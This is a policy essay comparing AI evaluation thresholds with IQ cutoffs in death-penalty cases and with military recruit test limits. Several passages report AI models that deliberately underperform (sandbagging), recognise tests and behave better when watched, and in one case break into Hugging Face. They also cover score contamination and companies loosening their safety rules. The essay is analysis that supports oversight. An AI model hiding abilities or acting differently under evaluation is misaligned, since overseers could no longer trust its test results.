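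Researchers have tried checking small models for below-chance scores, a test designed to catch people who fake poor performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging (2026)* reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, mostly chose answers by their position in the list, with about 58% of its answers in two positions. This is very different from how a person behaves when they know the right answer and avoid it, so the test may miss a model that is sandbagging. An unusual pattern of answers could be a better sign, but the same paper describes detection methods as underdeveloped.

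In 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested whether hidden abilities can be detected. One team trained models to hide abilities, or sandbag, and another tried to tell those models from ones that were really weak. The second team could not do so reliably, and methods based only on the models' answers failed. A little extra training worked much better. Training on even one correct example of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

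Effort tests have the same problem with false alarms when used on AI models, but the consequences are less serious. If an afternoon of extra training gives a model a dangerous skill it really lacked, an attacker with access to the model's files could probably do the same. A regulator would want to know that even if the model's original score was accurate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can save its best behaviour for tests only if it can tell when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. It gave each model 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which kind each was.

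AUROC measures how well each model told test transcripts from real ones. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

Those figures could be too low, because the score depends on how the question is worded. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the score by as much as 0.08. The figures also measure how well models can identify a test when asked. Models may not do this unprompted while working on a task.

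Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential (2026)* reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of tests of destructive coding, but in below 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models mention their suspicions less often in some settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)* found that they very rarely did so in its tasks, but treats this as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

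Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites research in which models that mentioned being in a test often behaved more safely, and other work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by altering its internal signs of recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* reports that a different group found that mentioning the test had little effect on reasoning models. Both can be true if recognising the test affects behaviour but mentioning it doesn't. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

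When a model recognises that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. A prisoner always knows that he is taking an IQ test, but his score is still useful if he tries. Similarly, a model that recognises a hacking test and still breaks into the network has shown that it can. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of how a model will behave when nobody is watching, since the model may behave well only because it believes it is being watched.

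### Training on the test

A model may also score too high because its training data included the test's questions and answers, a problem called contamination. This can happen by accident, since developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, where people discuss and republish benchmarks.

Sometimes a score is high enough to suggest cheating. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an old general-knowledge benchmark, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. To do so, it would have to give many of the wrong answers in the answer key. Like a below-chance score on an effort test, such a score is hard to explain unless the test-taker knew the official answers.

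Developers can also raise a score by picking the best of several results. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best result would on average be about two standard errors above their true score. The Army's trainees had the same kind of advantage with their three attempts.

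These practices help a company impress customers, but a company that wants to stay below a capability threshold has no reason to inflate its model's score on a test of dangerous skills. It does have a reason to inflate scores on tests of safeguards. If a company may release a powerful model only when the model refuses enough harmful requests, training it on the requests in the test would make it look safer than it is. A company could also have a reason to inflate capability scores if a contract rewards it for reaching AGI, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once did.

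### Gains that a limit does not count

Developers could escape much of the effect of a limit on pretraining loss without cheating. Ivanov found that open models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones.

Kaplan objects that companies could also cheat quite easily. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, summarises him as arguing that changes to training can make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Some evidence also supports his warning that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

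Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game the measure, but think others would probably notice the crudest attempts. They are less sure about changes that also have an honest purpose. If a company adopts a new training method that happens to raise its measured loss, an auditor may be unable to tell whether it has broken the rule. The Army and Navy's method of counting was similar, because their courses had a real purpose besides their effect on the statistics.

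Tying obligations to a model's release creates another gap. California's transparency report is due at release, so a company that first uses a model internally for months delays the report by the same amount of time, whatever its reason. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Anthropic's published data include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of its best public model. The delay matters most if the company is using the unreleased model to help build its successor.

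### Choosing the text

Loss also depends on the test text. Faisal reports that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable, because each company used its own text and units. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's shorter tokens make its loss look lower.

Nobody has accused either company of choosing its text to mislead. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI used one fixed set for all 13 models in its published series. This at least prevents it from picking a convenient text for each model. But under a binding limit, a company that could choose the text would want one that its model predicted badly. This would be like an expert choosing "Mexican norms" for one defendant, because in both cases somebody with an interest in the result picks the comparison. The remedy for both is to fix the comparison for everyone before anyone sees a score.

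### Why the death-penalty cases are closest

Recruits want high scores, but motivation alone won't get a recruit who can't do arithmetic through an arithmetic test. Coaching or a leaked answer key can help, but these take resources and often other people. Scoring low on purpose is much easier, since a prisoner who knows an answer can give a wrong one. A high score on new questions is therefore good evidence of ability, but someone with a low score may just not have been trying.

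An AI developer that wants to avoid regulation, like the prisoner, benefits from a low score. It can get one by having the model underperform or by testing it badly, with few tools and little time. Nobody can easily prove that weak elicitation was deliberate. The developer also has an advantage over the prisoner because it often runs the test itself, whereas the state can order its own IQ test of a prisoner.

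Companies also have a reason to advertise their models' abilities, which reduces this risk. A developer can't easily tell customers that its model is the best at finding software flaws while telling a regulator that it is poor at hacking. Courts use similar evidence from outside the test when they consider how well a prisoner managed a job or a household. Marketing claims are less useful for biological weapons, since no company advertises a model's ability to help make one.

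Regulators can also be much more suspicious of low scores than courts can, because a developer wrongly suspected of hiding an ability usually only has to pay for more tests.

### Comparing the remedies

Independent testers address the fault in the Army's course, where the people responsible for raising scores also supervised the test. Their work is limited by their access and their freedom to report. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR disclosed the removals and described what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, though that is better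 than having to trust Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who could check one another's work.

Fixed timing prevents people from waiting for a better result. For recruits, the Inspector General's answer was to use the score from before enlistment. A single early score would be a bad choice for AI, because later training can add much ability. A law could instead require tests after pretraining, after all later training and before a company uses the model internally, and require the developer to report every result. It could also require the developer to name its tests and set-ups in advance, making it harder to omit an inconvenient one.

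Neither remedy reveals a model that underperforms for an honest tester on the right day, so an audit is also needed. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training methods and data, and use extra training to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. Taylor's results suggest that this extra training can work, at least on models trained to sandbag in an exercise. Audits of many results can also catch what a single test misses, as Sims's did with the recruiters. But an auditor needs someone to act on the findings. The Inspector General had no power to make the Pentagon change its count, and its main recommendation was still unresolved when it published the December report.

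Penalties give people a reason to report honestly in the first place. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of detection × fine > gain from misreporting

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by hiding a result and avoiding a delay, and has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter this, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter very little. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover, which also applies to giving regulators misleading information, would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That would be enough to deter the company from hiding the result even if its chance of being caught were only 4%.

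A fine does not directly deter a model from hiding an ability without its developer's knowledge, and a developer punished only for lying might prefer not to find out. The law would also have to penalise developers for failing to look for hidden abilities, for example by setting a minimum standard of elicitation and treating any untested ability as present.

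## Should the number decide, and who may change it?

Even when testing is honest, people can disagree about how much a score should count. U.S. Supreme Court justices disagree about whether IQ scores above 70 should be enough to end a prisoner's case. The armed services have clear limits on low-scoring recruits, but officials have loosened them when recruits were scarce. Both problems are worse for AI, because a company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold can often change the threshold too.

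### Alito's case for a decisive number

Justice Alito argued for a decisive number in his dissent in *Hamm v. Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court case about the Alabama prisoner with five IQ scores between 72 and 78. He wrote that it is hard to find an objective standard for intelligence that does not depend on IQ. Without clear IQ criteria, he argued, Atkins cases will be "little more than battles of experts", and a prisoner's life will depend on which expert the judge believes. He expected the results to be arbitrary and unpredictable, which the Court has long tried to prevent in death-penalty cases by requiring clear and objective standards. He therefore thought a court should be able to reject a claim once a sound method puts the prisoner's IQ above 70.

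Alito also argued from the history of the exemption. Before 2002, juries weighed a defendant's disability case by case. *Atkins* replaced that with a category, which needs a boundary. He thought that if judges go back to weighing the details of each life, there is no longer a reason to have a category. The details judges weigh are also less relevant than those juries weighed. A jury could consider whether a man understood the consequences of his actions or could control himself, while a judge assessing adaptive functioning may consider how much he earned or whether he cooked his own food.

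Smith's own scores are a problem for this argument, because the methods that Alito accepts can give different results. Smith's median of 74 would end his case, while a composite score would let it continue if the tests correlate at 0.80. Two states could both follow Alito's rules and still treat the same man differently, which is the kind of arbitrary result Alito wants to prevent.

Requiring a single method would fix that, but the experts would then argue about the correlations and the age of the norms. That would still be some improvement, because an outsider can check a correlation more easily than an expert's overall impression of a person.

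### Hall's case for judgement

Justice Anthony Kennedy took the opposite view in his majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hall v. Florida*: "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." An IQ score is direct evidence of only one of the three elements of the diagnosis. Kennedy quoted the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which warns that some people with IQs above 70 have such severe problems in daily life that they function like people with lower scores. A judge who ends the inquiry at a score of 71 therefore relies on an imprecise measure of one element and ignores the other two.

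Psychologists usually assess adaptive functioning by interviewing people who know the person well, often with a standard questionnaire such as the Vineland scales. They ask about language and money, relationships, and practical tasks such as washing, travelling and holding a job. The main questionnaires also give scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so this part of the diagnosis has numbers too. But the evidence is hard to collect for a prisoner. Relatives have to remember what he could do decades earlier, and they may want to save him. Prison staff can't observe how well he shops or pays rent, because he never has to do either in prison.

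Adaptive functioning adds information that an IQ score lacks. Ryan Alexander and Cecil Reynolds (2020) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between intelligence and adaptive behaviour. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, only about 18% of people with an IQ of 70 or below would also score 70 or below overall for adaptive behaviour. The real share who qualify is higher, because clinicians can accept a serious deficit in one area of daily life instead of a low overall score. The requirement of poor adaptive functioning still excludes many people with low IQ scores, and it also supports the claims of some people just above the IQ cutoff.

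Hall's case supports Kennedy's view. Hall's siblings testified that he walked and talked much later than they did, and his trial lawyer compared his mental level to that of the lawyer's four-year-old daughter. Florida's rule prevented the court from weighing any of this evidence.

Smith's case is harder. He could read at an 11th-grade level, which the state's expert called "totally inconsistent with intellectual disability". Smith's own expert conceded that it was not consistent with the diagnosis. But his school records, his difficulties with other people and his struggles to live independently supported the diagnosis. The trial judge doubted some of the state expert's testimony because it contradicted what the expert had said in earlier cases, and found for Smith.

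Another judge might have believed the state's expert, and an appeals court could have upheld that ruling too, because appeals courts overturn findings of fact only for clear error. Appeals therefore do little to make results consistent. Alito had made a related complaint in *Hall*, that neither states nor doctors agree on which facts about daily life matter most.

In practice, the two sides disagree about a fairly narrow band of scores. Hall's lawyers did not challenge states' strict cutoffs at 75, and Alito accepts that courts must now allow for measurement error. About 2.5% of the population scores above 70 but no higher than 75, slightly more than the share who score 70 or below. Courts can use the score to settle most cases outside that band. Within it, the score is too imprecise and judgement is inconsistent, so the choice between them depends on which mistake is worse. Since a wrongful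 execution is worse than a long hearing, the court should hear the other evidence in these cases.

### Thomas's case for giving up

Justice Clarence Thomas would abandon the exemption. In a dissent in *Hamm* that no other justice joined, he argued that the Constitution's framers meant to ban cruel methods of punishment, not to protect a class of offenders. English common law spared people who could not tell right from wrong, but he estimated their IQs at about 25 in modern terms. He also called *Atkins* unworkable. The Court had to add rules about measurement error in 2014 and adaptive functioning in 2017, and in 2026 it still had no rule for cases with several IQ scores.

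The history shows that the boundary is hard to apply, but it is weaker evidence that the whole scheme fails, because the disputes concern prisoners near the line. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that the lower courts had not split over how to handle several IQ scores for one prisoner.

Hall's resentencing, long before *Atkins*, also shows what could happen without the exemption. The judge found substantial evidence of his disability but still sentenced him to death, and doubted the defence experts because they could not explain how such a disabled man had planned a robbery. If the category were abandoned, juries and sentencing judges would again have to settle arguments about disability, with no line to apply.

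### Project 100,000

Under pressure, the Defense Department lowered its own cutoff in October 1966, reducing the minimum AFQT score from 31 to 10 (Bateman, 2014). The programme was called Project 100,000, after the number of extra men it was meant to bring in each year. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) reports that 341,127 men had joined under it by the end of 1971. About 91% of them entered under the lower test standards and the rest under relaxed medical ones.

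Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, presented the project as part of the government's campaign against poverty. He believed the tests underestimated poor men and that military training would give them skills for civilian life. Congress had refused to pay for a similar plan in 1964, but McNamara didn't need its approval to lower the entry standards. He lowered them, although he said in the speech announcing the project that he did not believe they should be lowered.

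Many military leaders opposed the change, so in 1967 the department gave each service a quota. Dawson's *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps* (1994) reports that the Marines' share was roughly 38,000 men and that the Corps objected vigorously. Warne repeats claims that some Navy and Air Force recruiters coached bright applicants to score badly, to fill their quotas without taking men of low ability.

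According to Warne's review, the recruits had a median IQ of 83 and typically read at the level of a 12-year-old. About 37% were Black, compared with 11% of all Americans. The group did worse than other recruits on average, but most of its members met the military's standards.

| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training (to 1969) | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Received a minor punishment within two years | 13.4% | 8.2% |
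| Faced a court martial within two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached the rank of E-4 or higher within two years | 66.7% | 81.6% |

The gap was much larger in difficult jobs. The Navy gave 30 of the men extra help through a course in aircraft repair, but six (20%) still failed the final stage, compared with a usual failure rate of 1.2% for the training. In an Army study of four simpler jobs, low-scoring cooks and tank crewmen took five years or more to perform their tasks as well as other soldiers. Low-scoring repairmen and supply specialists never caught up.

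Critics accused McNamara of sending poor and Black men to die in Vietnam in place of the middle class. Warne replies that the plans for the project predated the war and that most of the men probably never served in Vietnam. The number of deaths is uncertain. One author gives 5,478, which nobody can verify, while extrapolating from an early report gives about 1,365. Among Marines in two samples from 1967 and 1968, 4.8% of the project's men died, compared with 4.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

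The evidence on life after the military is also mixed. A 1974 study of men aged 24 found that veterans of the project earned 7.5% to 12.8% more than similar men who had not served. Another study found that in 1986–87, full-time workers from the project earned 28% less per hour than non-veterans, and 16% of the project's veterans were unemployed, compared with 3% of non-veterans. About half of the project's veterans still thought their service had helped them. Neither study can separate the effect of service from differences between the men who joined and those who didn't.

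Warne called the project a "spectacular failure" in 2020, but he later reviewed the research and concluded that its results were mixed. That seems right, at least for the military. The project did not keep its promise to end poverty, but the old cutoff had excluded many men who could do simple jobs adequately.

The services also kept their old standards for re-enlistment, which often included a minimum test score. Only 32% of the Army's recruits from the project were eligible to stay. By then their officers had watched them work for about two years, which is much better evidence than an entrance test. A score may be a reasonable basis for a decision when little else is known, but it should count for less once there is a record of performance.

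### A limit that works in stages

Congress took more control of the number in September 1980, a month before the services corrected their faulty conversion table. According to the United States Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024), 10 U.S.C. § 520 limited Category IV to 25% of recruits across the armed forces for two years, and then to 20% of each service's recruits. It originally let the Secretary of Defense waive the limit for national security if Congress agreed, but Congress removed that power after three months.

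The Pentagon later adopted a stricter benchmark. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 1145.01* (2013), the services should take no more than 4% of their recruits from Category IV. *Navy to Accept Recruits with Lowest Test Scores as Recruiting Goal Grows* (2022) reported that the Navy, facing a higher recruiting goal, announced in December 2022 that it would take up to 7,500 such recruits in a year. Task & Purpose's *The Navy will now enlist recruits who score 10 on their ASVAB* put the maximum at 20% of enlistees, the same as the legal limit. The Navy therefore went beyond the Pentagon's benchmark without needing a waiver from the law.

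A year later Congress turned the 4% benchmark into law, with stages above it. For a service that enlists 40,000 people in a year, the limits work like this:

| Share from Category IV | Number of recruits | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | Up to 1,600 | No special approval |
| Above 4%, up to 20% | 1,601 to 8,000 | Approval from the Secretary of Defense, who must notify Congress within 30 days |
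| Above 10% | 4,001 or more | In addition, a preparatory course and an annual report to Congress |
| Above 20% | 8,001 or more | Not allowed |

Under a separate part of the law, applicants without a high school diploma must score at or above the 31st percentile, with an exception when a service needs them to reach its required strength. The law leaves recruiters free to judge individual high school graduates in Category IV, but it controls how many Category IV recruits a service can take and makes more officials responsible as the number grows. This stops a service from lowering its overall standard unnoticed.

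The Navy obtained approval to take more than 4% of its fiscal year 2024 recruits from Category IV, and ABC News' *Navy recruiting rebounds, but it will miss target* reported that roughly 17% were in that category. The Navy exceeded its goal of signing up 40,600 people, and the DoD Inspector General (2025) lists accepting lower scores among the measures that widened the pool of applicants.

The Navy did not seek approval for 2025 because it was leaving out of its count recruits who had improved their scores in its preparatory course. The Inspector General objected to this on 11 December 2025. One week later, a new defence law allowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026). A service may now leave out graduates who reach Category III in the fiscal year they enlist. A Senate committee had wanted to end the practice, but the final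 law did not do so.

Under this method, the Navy's share in March 2025 would be the 7.2% it had calculated. The Navy would still need the Secretary's approval but could avoid the mandatory course and report. Congress had the authority to make this change and made it publicly, which is better than letting the Pentagon reinterpret the law. But Congress had little evidence that a higher score after the course meant better performance later. The Congressional Research Service found no studies of how graduates of the course perform in their jobs.

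The early figures on who leaves are not very encouraging. 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Army and U.S. Navy Miscalculated Number of Low-Scoring Recruits* reports that 11.4% of the Navy's low scorers did not complete boot camp, compared with less than 6.5% of high scorers. Graduates of the Navy's academic course at first seem to do much better, because only 0.7% of them fail basic training, compared with 10% of ordinary recruits. But another 10.6% of them leave within the next six months, compared with 0.6% of ordinary recruits. Combining the two stages gives:

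- course graduates: 1 − (0.993 × 0.894) = 11.2% lost
- ordinary recruits: 1 − (0.900 × 0.994) = 10.5% lost

The two groups end up nearly level, although these figures leave out anyone who failed the preparatory course itself.

### Compute thresholds as filters

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who support compute thresholds, make the clearest argument in AI law against letting a number decide. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they argue that regulators should use training compute to find models that deserve attention, because it roughly tracks ability, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. But compute does not measure danger, so they would use tests of the model, rather than compute, to decide which protections it needs.

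Under *Hall*, an IQ score slightly above 70 opens a fuller inquiry. The EU's law works partly in this way, since its threshold creates only a presumption. California's threshold is decisive, but crossing it brings mainly paperwork, so a mistake does the developer little harm. A law that stopped a training run at 10^26 operations, whatever the model could do, would be much harder to defend.

Regulators should set a filter's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the models that matter, because later tests can clear the harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous. A high threshold selects 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, and a lower one selects 80, including all ten. If each examination costs $1 million, the lower threshold costs an extra $50 million and finds two more dangerous models. That is worthwhile if finding each one prevents more than $25 million of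 expected harm. California and New York's threshold is probably too high for this purpose, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than it requires.

### Automatic triggers when companies judge themselves

The argument for judgement depends on having a reasonably neutral judge. In Smith's case, each side had its own expert, and a judge with nothing to gain chose between them. When an AI company interprets its own safety policy, it chooses the experts, hears the evidence and stands to lose from a strict decision. Alito's worry about unpredictable judgement is therefore more serious for AI than for the death penalty. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself when the safeguards it had specified for Astra satisfied its rule about halting development.

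An automatic trigger would take some of these decisions away from the company. A law could require strong security for any model that breaks into an outside institute's test network in a set number of runs. The company could not avoid this requirement by arguing that the network was unrealistic or that its own safeguards were already adequate.

Whether a borderline model triggers the duty depends heavily on the number chosen. A model with a true success rate of 80% will reach a trigger of 10 successes in 12 runs only about 56% of the time. If the trigger is three successes, even a model with a true rate of 50% will reach it 98% of the time. A low trigger will catch some harmless models, so an outside body would need the power to lift the duty after a closer look.

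A high test score could trigger a duty without anyone's agreement, but a low score should not free a company from duties that other evidence supports, because it may result from weak elicitation or sandbagging. Under Alito's proposal, by contrast, an IQ score above 70 can end the inquiry in the state's favour. The company's own judgement would also remain useful, since its staff may notice a danger that the official test does not cover.

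### Who may move an AI threshold

AI thresholds go out of date so quickly that somebody must be able to change them. The table compares who can change them and what limits those people or bodies face.

| Threshold | Who can change it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| § 520 limit on Category IV | Congress; the Secretary of Defense can allow up to 20% | Notice to Congress within 30 days |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
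| California compute threshold | State legislature | An ordinary new law; a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027 |
| A company's capability threshold | The company | Mostly its own procedures and public criticism |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act tells the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission can do this without a new law, but it must give a technical reason and consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. They can also take away the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

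This caution can leave the threshold out of date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 (√3) during a six-month review. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024, but the threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026.

A company can change its policy in a day. If a large developer makes a material change to the safety framework that California law requires, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But unlike § 520, the California law doesn't limit how far a company may loosen its thresholds, and no outsider has to approve the change.

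### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their rules

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list of abilities that could trigger safeguards, saying it would handle that risk through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change. He said the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, and had left this out of its list of changes.

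The same revision added the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a less careful competitor, provided it stays more protective than that competitor. If every company kept such a promise, they could not lower their standards indefinitely in response to one another, because each would have to stay more protective than the others. But a single company without the promise could lead all the rest to lower their standards. The clause also lets OpenAI decide whether the conditions for using it are met.

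The following month, Anthropic made a small but badly timed change to its ASL-3 security requirement. Eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the requirement so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to systems handling the model's files. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not lower its standard at the last minute to meet it. The narrower requirement may have been more realistic, since trusted insiders are very hard to stop, but Anthropic had made the original promise before it knew how hard it would be to keep.

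Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, so this commitment also depends on its competitors.

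Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign for society's ability to manage the risks. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, but it also supports having someone else set the rule. A government could bind all the companies in its market, so none would fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying.

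A company that could never change its thresholds would soon be using bad ones, and some revisions don't weaken a policy. OpenAI had good reason to rewrite its rules after its model broke into Hugging Face in 2026. A law could allow such changes while removing the temptation to loosen a rule for a model that is about to break it. Stricter thresholds could take effect at once, while looser ones would apply only to models whose training began after the company published the change. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the security standard Anthropic had in place when it started training the model.
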